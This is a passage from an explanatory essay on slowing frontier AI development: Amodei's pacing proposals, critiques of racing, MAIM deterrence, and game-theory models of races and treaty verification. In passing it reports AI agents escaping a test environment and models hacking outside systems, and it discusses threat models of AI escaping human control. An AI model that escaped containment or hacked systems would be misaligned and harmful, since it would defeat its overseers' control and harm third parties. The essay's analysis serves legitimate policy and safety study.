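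1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, internal use or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.
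5. The government moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit is the newest idea. After a company finished training a model much more capable than any it had before, its researchers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. They could keep working with their older models in the meantime. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially if it saw the need. The aim is to break the loop in which each model immediately speeds up work on the next, and to give people time to study the new model before it influences its successor.

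Such a rule needs definitions that Amodei does not supply in the passage Häggström quotes. Somebody has to decide when a model has "significantly greater capabilities" than the last one, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small increments. Software engineers also do a lot of work that serves both research and ordinary products, and an inspector would have to decide whether to count it as research or product work.

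In September, Amodei had considered two methods for the fifth principle. One would limit the compute that companies use for research into new capabilities, and the other would block any model that reached a given level of capability without safety and security to match. By November he preferred the second, because it rewards a company for making its models safer. Parekh observes that this, together with the power to block training, comes close to a licence to train. Such a requirement differs greatly from the position in October, when the government would have needed to prove an imminent disaster in court.

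The November essay also treats state law differently from the draft bill. Amodei now says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. Anthropic has not turned the new principles into a bill, so legislators cannot yet tell how many of these changes a bill would keep.

All of this stops short of a general pause, which Amodei still rejects. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks that AI's benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

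Congress may consider the idea in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Democrats would try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto would take many Republican votes.

### Whether the rules favour the market leader

One objection is that Amodei is asking for rules that suit his own company. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but still thinks every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, since the government would require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Amodei acknowledges in the September essay that Anthropic's calls for regulation get it accused of "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has gained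 control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Others share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the possibility that the companies simply want to block new competitors. Anthropic's earlier appeal, in June, met similar doubts. It came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares, as Scientific American noted.

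Some of this criticism does not fit the November proposals well. A start-up far behind the frontier would be exempt, although a rising competitor would become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. The waiting period would most affect whichever company had the best new model, which has often been Anthropic. State laws and lawsuits would also cost Anthropic money. Karpf also accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself, but in November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

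The draft bill is better evidence for the critics, because Anthropic had to choose specific wording and chose wording that protected developers. Hashim suggests that the company had suffered from a capricious administration and wanted to protect itself from another attack. That is understandable, but it is still a private interest. It seems reasonable to conclude that Anthropic should not write the law, but this does not make a waiting period a bad idea. A rule can help both its author and the public, and Congress can draft it differently.

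In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that if AI companies believe they should slow down, they do not need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Amodei replies that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk, however carefully the others behave. This is the collective action problem, and it is a fair but partial answer to Sacks.

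But Anthropic has tested how much it will do alone. Its own waiting period for new models is 14 days, though safety and security teams may use them straight away. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

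According to The Straits Times, the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days shows the pressure from investors. Yet Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent on the morning it announced the wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors would punish a company for a slightly longer wait.

### How much time a slowdown at home would buy

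The more serious objection is that Chinese companies could overtake American ones. Parekh reports Amodei as saying that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China is seldom more than six to twelve months. Yet Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. If only American companies slowed down for that long, by his figures they would lose their whole lead and then fall behind.

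The waiting period alone would not create that problem, because it is too short. Häggström calculates that if there are six more generations of models before an AI escapes control, a 14-day wait after each one adds up to 84 days. With waits of 60 to 90 days, the same calculation gives roughly 12 to 18 months, which sounds much closer to what Amodei wants. But it assumes that all progress stops during each wait, when researchers would keep working with the previous model. This may help explain why Lifland's estimate for the same rule is only about two months.

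A domestic speed limit keeps the American lead only if it is too mild to gain much time for safety research.

Amodei's solution is to lengthen the American lead. He would combine rules at home with stricter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and would stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres. American companies would guard their models against theft, and the government would crack down on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Slower American progress might also slow China a little, if Chinese companies learn partly from American models.

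This could work for a while, but it conflicts with the hope of coordinating with Beijing, because a government that sees Washington trying to hold it back has less reason to believe that a joint slowdown is about safety. Supporters can answer that pressure gives China a reason to negotiate, much as Goldstein and Salib argue. They can also propose starting with subjects on which the two governments have less to lose. Before the September talks on AI between the two countries, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, recommended that they define urgent safety concerns and share research while continuing to compete.

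Amodei would say that the early steps make a later deal easier. He calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and a country that already inspects its own companies has something to offer in a negotiation. The United States would still have to persuade China to trust evaluators chosen by American companies or the American government. Until it does, the steps one country can take alone gain a few months, perhaps a year if export controls work well. That would be valuable if Amodei is right that researchers need only a year or two, but far too little if Scher and colleagues are right.

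## The case against seeking a binding limit

Supporters of a halt and supporters of gradual pacing both want limits that bind everyone. Many people reject that aim, for very different reasons. President Trump wants the United States to win the race. Some technologists think people will die if AI is delayed. Others regard AI as an ordinary technology that needs ordinary rules, and a few security thinkers would rather rely on threats than on treaties.

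### Winning as a form of safety

*Against racing to AGI* clearly states the case for racing, which it sets out to refute. The case assumes that developers can build AGI soon and that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every rival. It also assumes that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing for it or soon will be. If all of this is true, a country that slows down lets a rival gain control over its future.

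Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead also makes AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Unlike a country that is level with its rival, a country far ahead can use part of its lead to work on alignment at the critical moment, and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. Alexander wants a careful company in front for the same reason. This argument is the best version of the case for racing because it accepts that AI is dangerous.

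Trump is less worried. In September he said "we can put guardrails", but he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" "bringing up things that won't happen", as Superville and Tang report. Within days he called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that America would lose its edge under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable for what they create, but he also stressed staying ahead of China. Johnson's and Bessent's remarks appear in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays Reuters reports.

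The administration offers self-policing as the way to keep AI safe in the meantime. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei also signed, but called the accord only "a start".

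Self-policing has some advantages. Companies know their own models better than any official does, they can change their rules in a day, and they have reason to avoid a disaster that could ruin them. But a company's shareholders can lose only what they have invested, however many other people get hurt, so even a company that carefully protects its own interests will take too much risk with everyone else's. The signing also came at an unfortunate time. Basu notes that on the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

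The administration has not always acted as if the race decided everything. It has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be an odd choice if it believed that whoever wins in AI wins overall. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the administration has no consistent policy of racing.

### Lives lost to delay

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI would cause people to die, and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Advanced AI might cure diseases, counteract ageing and make everyone richer. If so, people who die during a delay will never receive those benefits.

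One argument for racing, which *Against racing to AGI* reconstructs, is that a delay would also slow alignment research, because researchers need capable systems to study and to use as assistants.

About 60 million people die each year. On the very generous assumption that powerful AI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A twenty-year halt would have to lower it by more than about 15 points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, these thresholds fall to about 0.075 and 1.5 points.

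This leaves out future generations, who would add to the case for caution, and AI's benefits other than longer lives, which would add to the case for speed. Even so, the argument looks much stronger against the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues plan for than against the year or two that Amodei wants. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and expects AI to end nearly all deaths soon after it arrives has a reason to refuse a twenty-year halt.

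That second expectation is doubtful, though it has some expert support. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. The slower that process is, the fewer lives would be lost by delaying frontier AI. The draft treaty would also leave medical AI legal, so only what more general models could add would be lost.

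### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their position on the view that AI will be adopted slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them, and they expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that superior intelligence alone would give an AI system power over people, and they expect people to stay in control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

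Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose non-proliferation, which means restricting who may build or release powerful models. They think governments could not enforce such restrictions for long, because the cost of building a given model falls over time. They also think restrictions would concentrate the technology in a handful of companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences that work whoever has the model. For example, email filters can stop AI-written scams, and software companies can use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

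The point about enforcement is good, and it also applies to the research ban that supporters of a halt want. If adoption takes decades, a few months' lead in building models is worth much less than Trump supposes.

But adoption can be fast inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research on the day it finishes training. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help suggests that this is already happening. Resilience also helps more against criminals who use AI than against a system that is looking for ways around the defences. OpenAI's agents did something like that in July, when they escaped a test environment. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better ordinary security would have stopped the agents. Perhaps it would have, but one contained incident can't settle whether it would also stop much more capable systems.

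### Deterrence without a signature

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the danger as seriously as any supporter of a halt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reject both leaving developers alone and an American dash for a monopoly on superintelligence, which rivals would try to stop. They also think a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could make them stop.

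They think rival states will restrain one another anyway, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It would work roughly like this:

1. One state nears superintelligence, most likely by letting AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved.
2. Its rivals feel threatened whatever happens next. If the state keeps control, it may gain weapons that defeat their nuclear deterrents. If it loses control, they suffer with everyone else.
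3. The rivals spy on the project and look for ways to disable it. Data centres for frontier training are too big and hot to hide easily underground, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt.
4. They begin with covert sabotage. If that fails, they move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on the data centres.
5. The state expects all this, so it holds back or chooses methods that alarm its rivals less.

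The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state would strike before its rival had finished building anything, instead of waiting to retaliate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage.

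To avoid a war, the states would have to tell one another which projects they consider intolerable, agree on which responses count as mild or severe, and avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Later they might accept inspections, carried out partly by AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest forms of this arrangement need no new treaty but that more stable ones include verification and enforcement. They think the threat of sabotage would give states a strong reason to accept inspections, without which they doubt states would rush to accept them.

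Critics have asked whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that tried would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions. Those drawbacks seem more likely to slow a determined state than to deter it, though slowing it may be enough.

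Timing is a bigger problem. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that automated research might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, which would leave states almost no time to act on a rival's hidden progress before it became decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. But they also argue that automated research could turn a small lead into an enormous one, in response to other critics who say that neither the United States nor China could gain a decisive lead because they are only months apart. MAIM therefore works only if AI improves fast enough to frighten rivals but slowly enough for them to intervene, and nobody knows whether it will.

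### What a race could cost the winner

*Against racing to AGI* grants the racers' assumptions but argues that the winner could still face a catastrophe. It lists five kinds: AI with the wrong goals takes over; a small group uses obedient AI to seize power; a rival starts a war to avoid being dominated; a series of smaller shocks breaks down society; or people gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control. Solving alignment would remove only the first. The rest require laws, negotiations and new institutions, which a country cannot speed up just because its models have improved.

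Racing would also weaken safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities does little good if the company can't risk stopping when it finds them.

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers differently, into being overtaken, war and loss of control. Two of the three researchers also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers should not count as independent support for each other. The newer paper's main addition is its argument about war. Officials can count missiles but not AI capability, so each side might enter a conflict expecting to win. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state falling behind might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system known as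 "dead hand". A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in war.

They also answer Aschenbrenner, whose plan assumes that China would not attack while America pulled ahead and that Washington would then use its lead to work on safety. The Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home. These are good objections to giving this government the lead, but a supporter of racing might conclude only that America needs a different government.

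### Whether winning would bring dominance

The case for racing depends on the winner gaining a decisive advantage, and *Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt that the first country to reach AGI would gain one. Very advanced AI might easily defeat today's AI but not a rival's AI that is only slightly less advanced. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which factories must still produce. A rival could steal the winning model, since AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels and would need the fourth or fifth to have a chance against a determined state. A rival could also sabotage the leader. And a country that races fast enough to pull far ahead may lose control of its AI, leaving nobody with the advantage.

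The paper illustrates its argument with payoffs for two countries. Higher numbers are better for the country concerned, and only their order matters.

| Outcome for a country | Racers' view | Counting the risks of a race | Doubting the winner's advantage | Adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
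| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The racers' view is a prisoner's dilemma. The next column adds the risks of a mutual race but is still a prisoner's dilemma, so those risks do not change what either country should do. Racing remains the better choice against a rival that holds back unless the prize for winning alone shrinks. In the final column, cooperation is worth more than winning alone, which makes it an assurance game. The paper is perhaps too generous to the racers, because it keeps the payoff for racing alone at 4 when it adds the risks, even though a country that races alone could also lose control of its AI. The payoffs also leave out the possibility that extinction would be far worse than defeat.

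*Against racing to AGI* argues that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. It takes no position on whether a country should race if its rival certainly will.

### How much the replies rest on guesses

A lot therefore depends on whether China is racing. The 2025 paper said nobody was yet in a true race to AGI, since governments were investing little, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies gave their models away. Rendall and colleagues say more cautiously that China is not obviously trying to beat America to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that American actors have constructed almost the whole story of such a race.

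This evidence is weaker than it looks. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so low government spending reveals little, and a secret programme would not appear in public statements. Chinese companies are certainly competing, whatever Beijing intends. But the evidence that China is seeking dominance is no stronger, even though American officials talk as if this were an established fact.

Estimates of the danger are just as uncertain. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The same experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many researchers have since moved that date much closer. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or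 that it poses none. They think that even a modest chance of extinction justifies caution. A supporter of racing can reply that even a modest chance of permanent Chinese rule justifies racing, so the two sides have to compare probabilities that nobody can measure.

### Why deterrence may be temporary

Sabotage works only while frontier AI depends on a few large, visible data centres. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better chips and new ways of spreading training across many sites will eventually make those centres unnecessary. Before then, AI companies may learn to protect themselves so well against hackers and spies that a rival can threaten them only with missiles. A state might then bomb a data centre because of faulty intelligence and start a nuclear war.

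Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over a project that looks harmless. But they think a superpower might risk an attack if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Neither side disputes that MAIM would be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold "for some years", until states can move to something easier to verify. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that this might provide useful time, but leaves open whether states should try it. Rendall and colleagues recognise that better algorithms would also undermine a treaty that limits computing power. They put more hope in safety research that countries do together or share, as the United States did during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear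 weapons.

### Which views leave room for a treaty

Trump's position leaves the least room for a binding limit. Accepting one that bound the United States and China equally would mean giving up the victory he wants, and Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse one that kept it permanently in second place. Trump has mentioned guardrails, and the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", but those would be American rules. Garekar thinks global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident.

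People who worry about the harm from delaying AI would reject a long halt on almost any terms, but they have no reason to oppose an agreement that causes little delay, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against capping training and controlling AI models like enriched uranium. Even if they are right, governments could still agree to report incidents or share defences against cyberattacks.

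Hendrycks and his co-authors object only to unenforceable promises. The deterrence they propose would lead to inspections, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would itself permit sabotage as a last resort. The two groups disagree mainly about whether threats should come before a treaty or be part of it.

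## Whether holding back can be a rival's best choice

Treaties, inspections and threats of sabotage are all meant to make racing a worse choice than holding back. How hard that is depends largely on how dangerous a rival thinks racing would be.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 1, and a disaster would leave both with 0. If both hold back, the risk of disaster is 5 percent and they split the prize equally, so each expects 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. If only one holds back and no disaster follows, the other takes 90 percent of the prize.

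Let p be the risk of disaster that a rival expects if it breaks away. Breaking away is then worth 0.9 × (1 − p), which is less than the 0.475 from holding back only if p is above about 47 percent. A rival could believe that breaking away had a one-in-three chance of ruining everyone, itself included, and still expect to do better by breaking away.

A rival who puts the risk at 10 percent values breaking away at 0.81, so something has to deter it. Suppose that if the other side finds out in time, both return to an open race worth 0.35 each, which is what equal rivals would expect if racing carried a 30 percent risk of disaster. If q is the chance of detection in time, breaking away is worth 0.81 − 0.46q. This falls to 0.475, the value of holding back, when q is 0.335 / 0.46, or about 73 percent.

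| Risk the rival expects if it breaks away | Value of breaking away undetected | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 77% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 73% |
| 30% | 0.63 | 55% |
| 40% | 0.54 | 34% |
| Above 47% | Below 0.475 | None |

The threat to resume racing is believable because a rival that kept waiting would expect a payoff of only about 0.09, compared with 0.35 from an open race. The threat deters more when a race would be worse for both sides. If an open race were worth only 0.20 to each side, a 55 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter the rival who expects a 10 percent risk.

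### When disaster is worse than defeat

In the example, a disaster is no worse than losing the whole prize. Many people would say extinction is much worse than coming second. If a disaster is worth −1 instead of 0, the risk of disaster needed to deter a rival without any detection drops from 47 percent to 25 percent.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a model of two states around this point. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control of superintelligence, and pausing carries none. The key number is C, the cost of losing control divided by the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states, in a version where the winner takes everything and small leads matter a lot, their formulas give three outcomes:

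- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

The wide middle range is the assurance game. Reducing the advantage of winning also helps. If the loser still gets 30 percent of what the winner gets, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

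A clear lead creates a different problem, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The leader can pause because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard races because that is its only chance. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states behaved the same way. By the same formulas, it would pause even against a racing rival once C passed about 1.4, while the laggard would not join the pause until C passed about 3.6. These figures suggest that a state far behind can be harder to bring into a pause than an equal, although Roussel and colleagues think a race is most likely between near equals, who gain most from cutting corners.

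Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, and a third co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*. The model doesn't depend on anyone's sympathies, but its result does depend on the choice of 15 percent and on the assumption that pausing removes the risk entirely.

### What rivals know about each other

Real rivals have to guess at each other's strength, and knowing more does not always make them safer.

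Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety level, wins. A winner with a safety level of 70 percent has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes hostility, which measures how much a team minds another team succeeding. At full hostility, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

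Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any team's skill, even its own | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full hostility | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full hostility | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half hostility | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, full hostility, skill varies twice as much | 0% | 33% | 42% |

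More hostility between teams always makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

A race is safest when no team knows its own skill or its rivals', because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help. When every team knows everyone's skill, the danger comes from close races, in which a small sacrifice of safety can decide the winner. Whether this is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own skill depends on how hostile the teams are and how much skill matters.

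In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a state slightly behind might still win. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Open information is riskier than secrecy only if the race is very decisive. Otherwise it tends to reduce risk, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

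They illustrate this with two Cold War races. In 1957, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built rapidly. By 1961 the United States had learned that secrecy had hidden a wide gap in its own favour, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, but it went on to build more than a thousand by 1965. In the satellite race, the gap was narrow and everyone could see it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States gave new priority to its delayed programme and launched its own satellite four months later. The two examples show both effects but can't confirm the model.

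A laggard's hostility also affects how it responds to being behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that the laggard avoids a risky technology until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Citing an earlier version of that work, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a wider gap lowers the risk between mildly hostile states but raises it between bitter enemies.

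These models concern rivals without an agreement. Inspections under a treaty would reveal how capable each side was, which would help to deter cheating. But if two countries published their capabilities without limiting them and found they were nearly level, each might race harder. By Amodei's account, the leading American developers are only a few months apart, so disclosure rules for companies carry the same risk unless limits come with them.

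### Why fast shifts in power undermine promises

Fearon (1995) explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rivals can know everything about each other and still fail to make a deal. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is always some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. But no court can make a state keep its word, and a state that grows stronger will want to renegotiate.

Fearon imagines a rising state, A, and a declining state, B. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ today and will be p₂ from tomorrow on. A can offer B everything today, but it cannot commit itself to modest demands tomorrow. If c is B's cost of war and δ is the weight that both states put on each later period compared with the one before, B does better to attack now whenever

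δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

B attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power compared with the cost of fighting. It may attack even if it doesn't expect A to invade, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger. Powell (2006) found in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power also explain why states strike first to gain a military advantage, and why they fight over things that affect future bargaining power.

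AI could shift power faster than Russia's growth before 1914, one of Fearon's examples. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that pre-emptive war is a significant risk before any state develops superintelligence. The argument also weakens the case for Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then negotiate a safety regime, because China would have little reason to trust promises from a country about to become strong enough to ignore them.

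Rivals can often cooperate because they will deal with each other again, so one who cheats loses future business. Fearon describes two gunslingers for whom this does not work. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim could not retaliate, so the prospect of meeting again does not deter the shooter. A treaty on AI would have the same problem if a secret breakthrough gave one side permanent dominance. If the breakthrough gave only a temporary lead, the other side could still punish the cheating later, and repeated dealings would help.

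Fearon notes that one solution is for the rising state to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a similar deal, in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Both sides then have a reason to keep the bargain, but when technological leadership is very valuable, whether the deal can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

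Openness may also help rivals hold back. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a blog post on work by Debs and Monteiro, points out that if rivals can fully observe a military build-up that takes time to have an effect, they can deter it before it shifts the balance of power. War then requires some uncertainty about what the other side is building. In AI, a secret improvement in training methods could create that uncertainty.

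### Two companies that might pace themselves

The argument about observation also applies to companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without any law. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, and once the better firm's model gets ahead of it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

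The result depends on how dangerous a race would be. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed of development. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability grows.

| Danger of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; steady joint pacing fails |
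| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; racing at all times fails |

In the middle range, both firms would earn more if they paced themselves. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two level firms that keep pace with safety research each earn a value of 0.40, against about 0.345 if they race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing straight away. That small loss is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm in the race.

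Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. But no speed of safety research rules out a race. Fudenberg and Koh leave out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Firms that cared about that harm would find it easier to cooperate.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can use a new model internally before its rival learns about it can race during that time and keep its lead even if the rival then starts racing too. In the middle range of danger, pacing may work if the delay before the rival finds out is short, but it fails if the delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. This gives a selfish company a reason to want evaluators, provided its rivals admit them too and learn what they find.

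### An agreement with a clock

Another difficulty with a pause between countries is that their stocks of chips may keep growing while development stops. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines how this would affect a deal, using several inputs from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that, at full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way, and that compute doubles every six months.

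The follower starts six months behind the leader. It does its own research and also copies the leader's advances. Copying closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

A simpler version of the calculation holds the speed of the follower's own research constant. If that research closes an amount a of the gap each month, copying closes a share δ, and the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

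T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

If copying the leader provides about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress, a leader that pauses alone has twice its original lead time before the follower catches up, which is still only about a year.

If both countries pause but continue their safety research, the gap in capability stays the same while compute keeps growing. A secret advance, meaning hidden development beyond the agreed limit, will go faster the later it begins, because the cheater will have more chips. The leader's response window, the time it has to act before the secret advance becomes decisive, therefore gets shorter even if neither country has broken the deal.

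Gan then asks whether both countries would want to keep such an agreement. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the rival that keeps waiting gets 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, as in the worked example, and the chance of detection needed for deterrence is calculated the same way: (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. This is far below the worked example's 73 percent because a country that is caught loses more. The return to racing leaves it 1.5 worse off than if both had complied, compared with only 0.125 in the worked example.

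Inspectors must have that 32 percent chance of finding a secret advance within the response window, so a shorter window requires faster and more expensive inspections. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains by cooperating. In Gan's example, inspectors working at that spending limit would take about 18 months on average to discover a secret programme (a rate of about 0.056 discoveries a month). At that rate, they have a 32 percent chance of finding it in time only if the window is at least 6.9 months long.

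| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
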